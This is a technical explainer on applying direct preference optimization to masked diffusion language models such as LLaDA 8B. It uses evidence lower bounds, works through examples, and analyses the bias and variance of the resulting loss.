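# Direct preference optimization for masked diffusion language models using evidence lower bounds

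## Masked diffusion language models and learning from preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the better answer relative to the worse one, which requires calculating both probabilities. Most language models write from left to right, and for these the calculation is exact and takes little compute. Masked diffusion language models fill in blanks in no fixed order, and the exact calculation is generally impractical for them. The usual substitute is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a number that never exceeds the log-probability the model assigns to a text. Researchers estimate it by blanking out random parts of the answer and measuring how well the model restores them, but the estimate is noisy.

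In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied DPO with this substitute to LLaDA 8B, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, VRPO, consists mainly of ways to make the estimate less noisy. The preprint appeared in May 2025, and the peer-reviewed version came out in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

### Two ways of writing a sentence

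A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A left-to-right model gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models*, write this as the chain rule of probability, and in logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \pi(y^i \mid x, y^1, \dots, y^{i-1})$$

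Here x is the prompt, y the answer, L the answer's length in tokens and π the model. For example, the prompt might be "Where is Paris?" and the answer "It is in France", with each word counted as one token. If the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in turn, the answer's probability is their product, 0.216, and its log-probability is −1.53 (natural logarithms throughout). The network computes all four probabilities in a single pass because a causal mask stops each position from using later tokens.

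Masked diffusion starts with a forward process that destroys text. It replaces each token of the answer with a mask symbol, independently and with probability t. This number, called the timestep, ranges from 0, where the answer is intact, to 1, where it is fully masked. Each random result is called a masked copy. The network receives a masked copy and the whole prompt, and for every masked position at once it outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. It has no causal mask, so it uses the visible tokens on both sides of a gap. Training raises the probability of the original tokens. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, point out that this is nearly the training recipe of BERT, an older fill-in-the-blank model. The main change is that the share of masked tokens varies at random, which turns BERT into a model that can generate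 text from scratch.

Generation runs in reverse, starting from an answer made entirely of masks and moving t from 1 down to 0. In a step from t to a smaller value s, each remaining mask becomes a token with probability (t − s)/t and otherwise stays a mask. In practice, LLaDA usually keeps the network's most confident predictions, rather than a random selection, and masks the rest again. It can also decode block by block, splitting the answer into consecutive blocks and filling in each by diffusion before starting the next.

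A masked diffusion model's outputs do not directly give the probability of an answer such as "It is in France". If all four words are hidden, the network predicts each one independently, so the product of those predictions ignores how the words fit together. If only "France" is hidden, the prediction uses the other three words, which the model would have had to produce first. The answer's probability therefore depends on the steps the model took to reach it, and many sequences of steps are possible.

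In the limit of very small steps, the tokens appear one at a time in a random order. Each order has its own chain-rule product, and the probability of the answer is the average of these products over all orders, of which there are 24 for four tokens. Different orders share some partially masked sequences, which reduces the work, but the calculation still needs one network pass for every non-empty set of masked positions, or 15 passes for four tokens and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. Kuleshov and colleagues treat the partially masked sequences as latent variables and note that the log-likelihood of a latent variable model is generally intractable.

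### The lower bound

The log-probability is the log of an average over unmasking orders. The log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs, so averaging the logs instead gives a lower bound on the log-probability, the ELBO. The ELBO splits into separate terms for separate tokens, so a program can estimate it by sampling only a few of them.

Zhu and colleagues give two formulas for it in an appendix. The first draws a timestep and masks each token with that probability:

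$$B_\pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U[0,1]}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_t}\!\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[y_t^i = \mathrm{M}]\, \log p_\theta(y^i \mid y_t, x)\right] \le \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here 𝔼 is an average over random draws, U[0,1] is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, y_t is the masked copy, and M is the mask symbol. The network with parameters θ computes p_θ. The indicator **1**[·] is 1 for hidden tokens and 0 for the rest, so the sum includes only hidden tokens. The factor 1/t scales the sum up to the full length of the answer. For example, if a tenth of the tokens are hidden, the sum covers roughly a tenth of the answer, and multiplying by ten corrects for this.

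The second formula draws a whole number l, with every value from 1 to L equally likely, and hides exactly l tokens chosen at random:

$$B'_\pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{l \sim U\{1,\dots,L\}}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_l}\!\left[\frac{L}{l} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[y_l^i = \mathrm{M}]\, \log p_\theta(y^i \mid y_l, x)\right]$$

The two expressions have the same value because both give each set of l hidden tokens a total weight of (l − 1)!(L − l)!/L!. One can check this by integrating t^(l−1)(1 − t)^(L−l) over t for the first and by counting subsets for the second. They behave differently as estimators, which is why Zhu and colleagues train with the second.

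### Four tokens by hand

We return to the example "It is in France", this time with invented network outputs. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the probability of a correct guess depends only on how many tokens are hidden and whether the token being guessed is "France" or one of the three short words.

| Tokens hidden (l) | Probability of "It", "is" or "in" | Probability of "France" |
|---|---|---|
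| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Suppose the first draw is l = 1 and hides "is". The weight L/l is 4, so the estimate is 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42. A second draw gives l = 3 and hides "is", "in" and "France". The weight is now 4/3, and the estimate is 4/3 × (log 0.6 + log 0.6 + log 0.4) = −2.58, about six times the first, although the answer and the network are the same. If a draw hides the whole answer, the estimate is −3.69.

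This example has only 15 possible maskings, so the exact values can be computed. Averaging over all the maskings with the right weights gives an ELBO of −2.01. Averaging the products over all 24 orders gives a probability of 0.139, whose logarithm is −1.97. The ELBO is 0.04 below the true log-probability, a much smaller difference than the gap between the two draws.

The formula with 1/t does worse on the same example. Hiding only "is" gives −0.42 if t was 0.25, −1.05 if t was 0.1 and −0.21 if t was 0.5, although the network's input is identical each time. At t = 0.1 there is also a 66% chance that nothing is masked, which makes the estimate zero. If t can go all the way down to 0, the variance is infinite, because a single token is hidden with probability proportional to t and its squared weight is 1/t², and the product, 1/t, has an infinite integral near zero. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025),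 in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, the paper that introduced LLaDA, had already found the L/l version more stable for scoring text.

### Monte Carlo estimation, bias and variance

Monte Carlo estimation approximates a full average by averaging a few random draws. The ELBO averages over two random choices, the timestep and which tokens to hide. A program draws n_t timesteps, makes n_y masked copies at each, runs the network on every copy and averages the results. The total number of copies, n = n_t × n_y, is the sampling budget. Each copy requires one pass through the network, so doubling the budget doubles the computation.

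An estimator's bias is the difference between its average over all possible draws and the quantity it is meant to estimate. The sampled ELBO is an unbiased estimate of the ELBO, so its average in the example is −2.01. It is a biased estimate of the log-probability, however, because that average is 0.04 too low. A larger budget cannot remove this bias, since every extra draw also averages −2.01.

The variance of an estimate is its mean squared distance from its average. In the example, an estimate from one masked copy has a variance of 1.48 and a standard deviation, the square root of the variance, of 1.22. Averaging n independent copies, each with its own freshly drawn l, divides the variance by n, so eight copies reduce the standard deviation to 0.43. That is still ten times the shortfall of the bound. The probabilities are invented, so the example proves nothing about real networks, but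 it shows that more computation reduces the sampling error and leaves the shortfall of the bound unchanged.

### The preference loss

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one themselves. The older way of using such judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to predict them and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the language model can be trained on the judgments directly, without a separate reward model.

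It begins with the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how people choose. Each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that people prefer y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser) depends only on the difference in reward:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%.

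Next comes the goal of training. The model in training is the policy, π_θ, and a frozen copy of the starting model is the reference, π_ref. The policy should earn high reward without drifting far from the reference, so the objective subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another; it is zero when they coincide. The positive number β sets the price of drifting. This problem has a known exact solution, in which the best policy π* takes the reference and reweights each answer by its reward:

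$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, and nobody can afford to compute it. But solve the equation for the reward and the result is r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x), where the troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences in terms of two language models, and the DPO loss fits the policy to the recorded preferences through it:

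$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average runs over the pairs in the training data. The number inside the sigmoid, called the preference score, measures how much more the policy favours the better answer over the worse one than the reference does. At the start the policy and the reference are identical, so the score is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose that after some training the better answer has log-probability −20 under the policy and −22 under the reference, while the worse answer has −31 under the policy and −30 under the reference. With β = 0.2, the value used to train LLaDA 1.5, the score is 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.44.

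The score also determines how much each pair changes the parameters. The gradient (the direction in which training moves them) raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, and is scaled by β and by σ(−score). A pair therefore has little influence if the policy already gives it a high score, and much more if the policy ranks it the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting can make the model degenerate. With the weighting, DPO matched or outperformed the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

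All of their language models generated text from left to right. Each preference pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each of the two answers under each of the two models, and left-to-right models can compute all four exactly. A masked diffusion model gives only estimates, which vary as they did in the four-token example.

### LLaDA 8B, the starting model

Nie and colleagues, at Renmin University of China and Ant Group, released LLaDA in February 2025. They trained the 8B version from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, using 130,000 hours on Nvidia H800 GPUs, and then taught it to follow instructions with 4.5 million prompt-response pairs. During instruction training they masked only response tokens and left the prompt intact, as scoring an answer for DPO also requires.

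Before instruction training, LLaDA 8B was competitive with Meta's LLaMA3 8B, a left-to-right model trained on 15 trillion tokens. It scored 70.7 against 53.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 33.5 against 34.2 on the programming test HumanEval. After instruction training, it trailed on HumanEval, 47.6 to 59.8. Nie and colleagues attributed their slightly weaker results to the lack of a reinforcement learning stage, which LLaMA3 had, and left that stage to future work. The near-tie on HumanEval before instruction training fits their explanation. Weaker instruction data, which they suspected when a few other scores fell, could also explain the later gap, and their experiments do not separate the two causes.

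LLaDA 8B is no longer the strongest model of its kind. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled the LLaDA line to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a new 8B model trained from scratch and notes that the original lagged behind strong left-to-right models such as Qwen2.5. Companies have also built diffusion language models. Nvidia's Nemotron Diffusion uses masking, while Google's Gemma Diffusion corrupts text with random tokens instead. But LLaDA's weights are public, and Kuleshov and colleagues call it the default target for post-training research.

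LLaDA 1.5 came out of that research, from an overlapping group of authors. Zhu and colleagues froze one copy of the instruction-trained LLaDA 8B as the reference and trained another as the policy on 350,000 preference pairs.

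## Replacing likelihoods with lower bounds in the preference loss

Zhu and colleagues replace each of the four log-probabilities in the DPO loss with an ELBO and keep the rest of the loss. With the prompt left out of the notation, the loss on one pair is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO\text{-}E}}(y_w, y_l; \theta) = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w, y_l)\big)$$

$$s_\theta(y_w, y_l) = \beta\big[B_{\theta}(y_w) - B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \beta\big[B_{\theta}(y_l) - B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big]$$

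Here B_θ is the ELBO under the policy and B_ref is the ELBO under the reference. The preference score s_θ increases when the policy's ELBO rises on the better answer or falls on the worse one.

The idea came from image generation, where diffusion models start from noise and remove it in steps, and their likelihoods can't be computed directly either. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) credits the adaptation to Diffusion-DPO, a 2024 method by Wallace and colleagues that replaces the log-ratio of policy to reference with how much better the policy removes noise than the reference does. The ELBO justifies this replacement because it is a weighted sum of denoising errors, although in practice people often set the weights to a constant. Zhu and colleagues keep the ELBO's own weight, the factor L/l from the formula with a fixed number of hidden tokens.

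### One training step

In its plainest form, where every ELBO gets its own random masks, a training step goes as follows.

1. Take a prompt with its better answer y_w and its worse answer y_l.
2. Choose one answer and one model. Draw a whole number l between 1 and the answer's length L, hide l of its tokens at random, and leave the prompt intact. Repeat until there are n masked copies.
3. Run the model on each copy, add up the log-probabilities it gives the hidden tokens, and multiply by L/l. The average over the n copies is the ELBO estimate.
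4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other three combinations of answer and model.
5. Put the four estimates into the formula for s_θ to get an estimated score ŝ.
6. Compute −log σ(ŝ) and update the policy by gradient descent. The reference stays frozen.

Each pair costs 4n passes through a network, and the 2n passes through the policy also need a backward pass for the gradient, which is

$$\nabla_\theta \hat{\ell} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\hat{s})\, \big[\nabla_\theta \hat{B}_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \hat{B}_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

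Training makes the policy better at predicting masked tokens in the preferred answer and worse at predicting them in the rejected one. The reference model affects only the weight σ(−ŝ).

For LLaDA 1.5, Zhu and colleagues also add the fill-in-the-blanks loss from instruction training, with a weight of 0.05, to keep training stable. They pack several samples into one sequence of 4,096 tokens and use an attention mask to block attention between samples. They train the policy for one pass over the data, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

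### One pair, worked through

We reuse the prompt "Where is Paris?", with "It is in France" as the better answer and "It is in Spain" as the worse one, and again invent the network's outputs. Both models restore the short words with the same probabilities as in the earlier example but differ on the country.

| Tokens hidden | "France", reference | "France", policy | "Spain", reference | "Spain", policy |
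|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Averaged over all 15 maskings, the better answer's ELBO rises by 0.39, from −2.01 under the reference to −1.62 under the policy. The worse answer's ELBO falls by 0.47, from −3.11 to −3.58. With β = 0.2, the score is 0.2 × (0.39 + 0.47) = 0.17, and the loss is 0.61, down from 0.69 at the start of training. In a real training step, each ELBO would be estimated from a few randomly masked copies, so it would scatter around these values. The next section covers this separate source of error.

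The policy's true probability of writing "It is in Spain" has risen slightly, from 4.8% to 5.2%, even though the loss indicates that the policy has improved on both answers. We can compute the true probabilities here because there are only four tokens.

### The gap between the bound and the log-probability

To see how that can happen, write each log-probability as its ELBO plus a gap G, which is never negative:

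$$\log \pi(y) = B_\pi(y) + G_\pi(y), \qquad G_\pi(y) \ge 0$$

Putting this into the original DPO score gives the ELBO-based score plus a correction:

$$s_{\mathrm{DPO}} = s_\theta + \beta\Big(\big[G_\theta(y_w) - G_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \big[G_\theta(y_l) - G_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The correction is zero only if the policy's gap exceeds the reference's by the same amount on both answers. The gaps can be large. For example, a gap of 50 cancels if it is the same in both models, and an increase of 3 during training cancels if it occurs on both the better and the worse answer.

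In the worked pair this condition fails.

| | Reference | Policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is in France": ELBO | −2.01 | −1.62 | +0.39 |
| "It is in France": log-probability | −1.97 | −1.62 | +0.35 |
| "It is in France": gap | 0.039 | 0.004 | −0.035 |
| "It is in Spain": ELBO | −3.11 | −3.58 | −0.47 |
| "It is in Spain": log-probability | −3.03 | −2.96 | +0.07 |
| "It is in Spain": gap | 0.075 | 0.621 | +0.546 |

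The true DPO score is 0.2 × (0.35 − 0.07) ≈ 0.06, about a third of the ELBO-based score. Most of the apparent progress came from widening the gap on the worse answer.

At the first step, the policy and the reference are identical, so their gaps between log-probability and ELBO cancel. The ELBO-based loss and the exact loss can still have different gradients, because the gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the ELBO plus the gradient of the gap, and the ELBO-based loss omits the latter. The reference has no trainable parameters, so only the policy's gap contributes.

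### Where the gap comes from

The gap has a concrete meaning in terms of the order in which a model fills in the blanks. Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, showed that masked diffusion models share a training objective with any-order autoregressive models. These write one token at a time in a random order. Let π(y | o) be the chain-rule product for the order o. The ELBO and the log-probability are then

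$$B_\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_o\big[\log \pi(y \mid o)\big], \qquad \log \pi(y) = \log \mathbb{E}_o\big[\pi(y \mid o)\big]$$

The gap therefore measures how much the sentence's probability varies with the order. Under the policy in the example, "It is in Spain" has probability 0.043 if the country comes out first, 0.108 if it comes second, 0.054 if third and 0.0024 if last. The larger values dominate the average, so it stays at 0.052. But the logarithm of 0.0024 is −6.03, which greatly lowers the average of the logarithms. The policy has learned to avoid "Spain" only when "It is in" is already filled in, and the ELBO exaggerates how much this reduces the sentence's likelihood.

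When the disagreement is mild, the gap is roughly half the variance of log π(y | o) across orders. For "It is in France" under the reference model, this approximation gives 0.041, and the exact gap is 0.039.

The gap would be zero if every order gave the same product of conditional probabilities. Conditional probabilities that come from a single distribution over sentences have this property, because the chain rule holds in any order. A network computes its predictions in a separate pass for each masking, so they need not be consistent with one another. A perfectly trained network's predictions would be consistent, because they would match the conditional probabilities of the data.

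### The defence of the substitution

In that sense, a good model should have a small gap, and this is the main defence that Zhu and colleagues offer. They have since stated it more carefully. In the 2025 preprint, they wrote that for a well-trained model the bias of the ELBO "is negligible, as demonstrated in prior works". In the 2026 proceedings, they wrote instead that prior works suggest the gap "can be small", but they left the phrase "negligible bias" in the section that introduces the loss.

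The caution is right. The prior works are three diffusion papers from 2015 and 2020, which predate large masked diffusion language models. Being well trained describes the starting model on text like its training data. Preference training then deliberately pushes the policy away from certain answers, and the relevant quantity is the change in the gap during this training. A short run with a low learning rate limits how far the policy can move, so we can hope the change is modest, but it could still differ between the two answers.

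The other defence is that the symmetric form of the loss and the smoothness of the sigmoid help to reduce the error. The symmetry cancels only changes in the gap that both answers share, which is the condition from the formula above, and the loss treats the two answers in opposite ways. On the better answer, it trains the policy to restore tokens well under every masking, much as pre-training did. On the worse answer, any drop in log-probability under any masking lowers the loss, and log-probability can fall without limit. Cutting one prediction from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers its logarithm by 2.3, even if most orders never use that prediction. I therefore expect the gap to grow more on worse answers than on better ones, though how much it grows in an 8-billion-parameter model would have to be measured.

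The smoothness argument is better. The function log σ has a slope between 0 and 1, so an error in the score changes the loss by at most its own size. In the worked pair, the mismatch between the gaps is 0.58, which β shrinks to an error of 0.12 in the score, and the loss is off by 0.05. But a smooth loss does not correct the direction of the gradient. Whatever weight the sigmoid gives the pair, the update still lowers the ELBO of the worse answer rather than its probability.

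### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The best-known criticism of ELBO-based training also concerns lowering a lower bound. It comes from *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a reinforcement learning method called Sandwiched Policy Gradient. The model generates a group of answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training raises the log-probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. Raising a lower bound is a sound way to raise the log-probability, which can never be below the bound. But lowering the bound doesn't guarantee a lower log-probability, which can stay the same or even rise, as in the "It is in Spain" example above.

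Their solution is to push down an upper bound for the bad answers. Up to a constant that does not depend on the model's parameters, it is

$$U_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log\, \mathbb{E}_{t,\, y_t}\!\left[\frac{1}{t}\, \mathbf{1}[y_t^i = \mathrm{M}]\; p_\theta(y^i \mid y_t)^{\gamma}\right], \qquad \gamma \ge 1$$

The logarithm is now outside the average, so a single very low prediction cannot dominate the result. In the worked pair, with γ = 1, this quantity rises from −2.97 to −2.95 for "It is in Spain". The true log-probability also rises, whereas the ELBO fell by 0.47. However, an estimate from a few masked copies is biased, because the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend an equal mixture of the upper bound and the ELBO.

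They started from LLaDA 8B Instruct and varied only how training treats answers with a negative advantage. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three answer lengths. MATH500 is a second mathematics test, and Countdown and Sudoku are puzzles.

| Treatment of bad answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Lower the ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
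| Lower the upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Lower the mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Lowering the ELBO of a bad answer doesn't guarantee that its likelihood falls, yet it works far better than ignoring the bad answers, and on Countdown it accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Replacing it with the upper bound alone adds 2 to 4 points on the puzzles and about 1 point on GSM8K, but loses a little on MATH500. Wang and colleagues chose the upper bound's γ from three values by test accuracy, and the ELBO version has no γ to tune, so the comparison slightly favors the upper bound. The mixture of the two bounds does clearly best on Sudoku, but they also prove that the best mixture has lower gradient variance than either bound alone, so some of its gain may come from less noise rather than less bias.

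In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Wang and colleagues write that one-sided approximations "can introduce significant policy gradient bias". I think the experiment supports a weaker claim, that the bias is real and lowers accuracy on some tasks but that a model can still learn a great deal from a method that doesn't correct for it.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GDSD*, go further and remove the likelihood from reinforcement learning. They object that the ELBO differs from the true likelihood by a gap they call non-negligible, citing other work. They add that the ELBO describes a model that fills in tokens in random order, which is not how LLaDA usually decodes, so the model in the loss is not quite the model that produces the answers. Their method computes what the network's predictions should be after one ideal reinforcement learning update and trains the network to match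 them, without estimating the probability of a whole answer.

On LLaDA 8B, Tang and colleagues report average scores of 89.4% on Sudoku and 83.1% on Countdown for the basic version of their method, against 82.4% and 69.9% for Sandwiched Policy Gradient, which was designed to fix the ELBO's bias. Their comparison also includes ESPO, which complicates the case against the ELBO because it uses the ELBO as its likelihood and still scores 86.0% on Sudoku and 81.0% on Countdown. ESPO also beats Sandwiched Policy Gradient on MATH500 but trails it on GSM8K. Tang and colleagues took some of these scores from the original papers and reran others, so small differences mean little. But ESPO's 11-point lead over Sandwiched Policy Gradient on Countdown suggests that other design choices can matter more than whether the bound is above or below the log-probability.

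The one-sided penalty applies directly to DPO, because half of the DPO gradient pushes down the ELBO of the worse answer. Wang and colleagues count LLaDA 1.5 among the methods with this problem. DPO's weight σ(−s) also shrinks as the score s rises, so if a pair's score rose because the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood widened, the pair loses influence before the policy has learned to avoid the worse answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that still produces bad answers will generate them again and be penalized again. DPO lacks this correction because its pairs are fixed in advance.

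Much of the harm that Tang and colleagues describe does not apply to DPO, though. Their main concern is the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, which many reinforcement learning methods use to reweight answers. This ratio exponentiates errors in log-probability, so a mismatch of 0.55, like the one on "It is in Spain", would make it wrong by a factor of 1.7. In DPO with β = 0.2, the same mismatch changes the loss by at most 0.11. DPO also learns from existing answers, so it does not need to correct for a sampling distribution. However, DPO still adjusts the probabilities of random-order generation, while users see text generated block by block.

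A guaranteed bound on the original DPO loss would need lower bounds for the policy on the better answer and the reference on the worse one, and upper bounds for the other two terms. LLaDA 1.5's loss uses four lower bounds, so in general it is neither above nor below the original loss. The upper bound on the likelihood cannot simply be put into DPO, because it comes with an additive constant. Wang and colleagues can drop this constant because it has no gradient, but in DPO anything added to the score changes the weight of the pair. Tang and colleagues mention EMBR, which learns from preference pairs by matching a diffusion language model's predictions to a target, an approach closer to their own.

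### Preferences over denoising steps

One can also avoid computing the probability of the finished answer by comparing generation paths, the sequences of partly masked texts that lead from an empty answer to a complete one. The model can compute a path's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. But applying DPO directly to whole paths would require running the network at every step. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that Diffusion-DPO avoids this in image generation by using Jensen's inequality to derive an upper bound on the loss over paths that can be estimated from single steps.

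Borso, Paglieri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models*, carried the idea over to discrete data such as text, in a method called D2-DPO. They treat generation as a continuous-time Markov chain, a process that jumps between states at certain rates. Cutting time into small steps gives a DPO loss over steps, and letting the steps shrink to zero gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{D2\text{-}DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\, D(y_t^w \mid y_w) - \beta\, D(y_t^l \mid y_l)\Big)\right]$$

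The average is over preference pairs, a random time t, and noisy versions y_t^w and y_t^l of the two answers at that time. D compares the jump rates of the policy with those of the reference, starting from the noisy text. Han and colleagues also used the step-by-step approach in their 2025 method, SDPO.

For a masked diffusion model, the step-by-step loss is close to the ELBO-based loss. In each step, the policy and the reference reveal a masked token with the same probability, (t − s)/t, and differ only in which token they fill in, so the reveal probabilities cancel in their ratio. Averaged over random paths to the answer y, the log-ratio of the two path probabilities equals B_θ(y) − B_ref(y). Both losses therefore use the same quantity, but the ELBO-based loss averages over timesteps before applying −log σ, while the step-by-step loss applies −log σ at each timestep and then averages. For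 example, if two equally likely timesteps give scores of 1 and −1, the ELBO-based loss is 0.69, the value for a score of zero, and the step-by-step loss is 0.81.

The step-by-step approach works with the paths that generate a text. Their probabilities are exact, so it doesn't need a bound to stand in for the likelihood of the finished text. But it has to assume that a preference between two finished answers also holds at every intermediate step. With the last word hidden, "It is in France" and "It is in Spain" are the same text, and a preference between them means little until the country appears. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey of the image literature, lists methods that give feedback at individual steps, which relaxes "the assumption of a static preference signal".

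Using the exact path that the model took would be more faithful to its real decoding, but Tang and colleagues point out that such methods need a lot of computation per gradient step. For preference data, the path may not exist. Zhu and colleagues replaced some of the better answers in their training set with answers from other language models, which LLaDA never generated. D2-DPO draws its noisy texts at random and so doesn't need a recorded path, but there is little evidence that it works at scale. According to Zhu and colleagues, Borso and colleagues validated it on small binary sequences.

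## Theory: what sampling noise does to the loss and its gradient

The ELBO-based loss has two sources of error, sampling and the gap between the ELBO and the log-probability. The estimated score ŝ is a sum of four unbiased ELBO estimates, each multiplied by β or −β, so it equals the true score s when averaged over random maskings. The loss computed from ŝ is still biased, and the sampling noise also changes how strongly each pair affects the model.

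In the worked pair from the last section, with one masked copy per ELBO and separate masks throughout, the variances of the four ELBO estimates add up, so the score variance is 0.2² × (1.48 + 0.97 + 4.84 + 16.92) = 0.97. The score averages 0.17, and a typical estimate is off by about 1. Most of the noise comes from the policy's ELBO on "It is in Spain", where the estimate is 4 × log 0.01 = −18.4 if the only hidden word is "Spain" and −0.4 if it is one of the short words.

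### An unbiased score and a biased loss

The loss −log σ(s) is steep for negative scores and nearly flat for large positive ones, so an estimate that is 1 too low adds more to the loss than an estimate that is 1 too high takes away. In the last section's example, equally likely scores of 1 and −1 gave an average loss of 0.81, against 0.69 at their average score of 0. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, under which the average output of a function that curves upward is at least its output at the average input. Zhu and colleagues state it for log σ, which is the negative of this loss and therefore concave.

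For any symmetric noise around a true score of 0, the average loss has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(\hat{s})\big] = \log 2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\log \cosh(\hat{s}/2)\big]$$

The first term is the noise-free loss of 0.69. The second is never negative and grows with the noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the average loss is 0.81. With standard deviation 10 it is 4.05, about the loss of a noise-free pair with a score of −4, where the policy strongly prefers the rejected response. Here the policy has no preference, so all the loss above 0.69 comes from sampling noise.

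The upper bound behind Diffusion-DPO includes this inflation by design. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the bound by moving the average outside −log σ. The average noisy loss is likewise an upper bound on the ELBO-based loss, and lowering it is reasonable. However, a policy can lower it either by ranking the answers better or by making its own estimates less noisy, and preference training is meant only to improve the ranking.

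Larger batches do not remove the bias. In the 2025 preprint, Zhu and colleagues split the variance of the loss over a batch of m pairs into one part from the choice of pairs, as in any preference training, and another from the random masks. Both parts shrink as 1/m. The bias does not shrink, because every pair contributes an inflated loss and averaging does not remove the inflation. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) covers the general problem, in which an estimate is passed through a nonlinear function and the results are averaged. The error stays above zero, however large the outer sample is, unless the inner sample grows too. In preference training, the inner sample is the set of masked copies.

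### Bounds on the error in the loss

Zhu and colleagues bound both kinds of error by the score variance. Write V for the variance of ŝ over random maskings, for a fixed pair of answers. Their Theorem 1, in the version published in 2026, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big|\ell - \hat{\ell}\,\big| \le \sqrt{V}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat{\ell}\,\big) \le 4V$$

where ℓ is the loss at the true score and ℓ̂ is the loss at the estimated one.

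The slope of log σ is always between 0 and 1, a fact the last section also used for the ELBO gap, so |ℓ − ℓ̂| ≤ |s − ŝ|. Averaging both sides shows that the mean absolute error of the loss is at most that of the score, which is at most the score's root mean square error. Because ŝ is unbiased, that root mean square error is √V, which proves the first half.

For the second half, the distance from ℓ̂ to its own average is at most the distance from ℓ̂ to ℓ plus the distance from ℓ to that average. The inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² turns this into

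$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat{\ell}\,\big) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\big(\hat{\ell} - \ell\big)^2 + 2\big(\ell - \mathbb{E}\hat{\ell}\,\big)^2 \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big(\hat{\ell} - \ell\big)^2 \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big(\hat{s} - s\big)^2 = 4V$$

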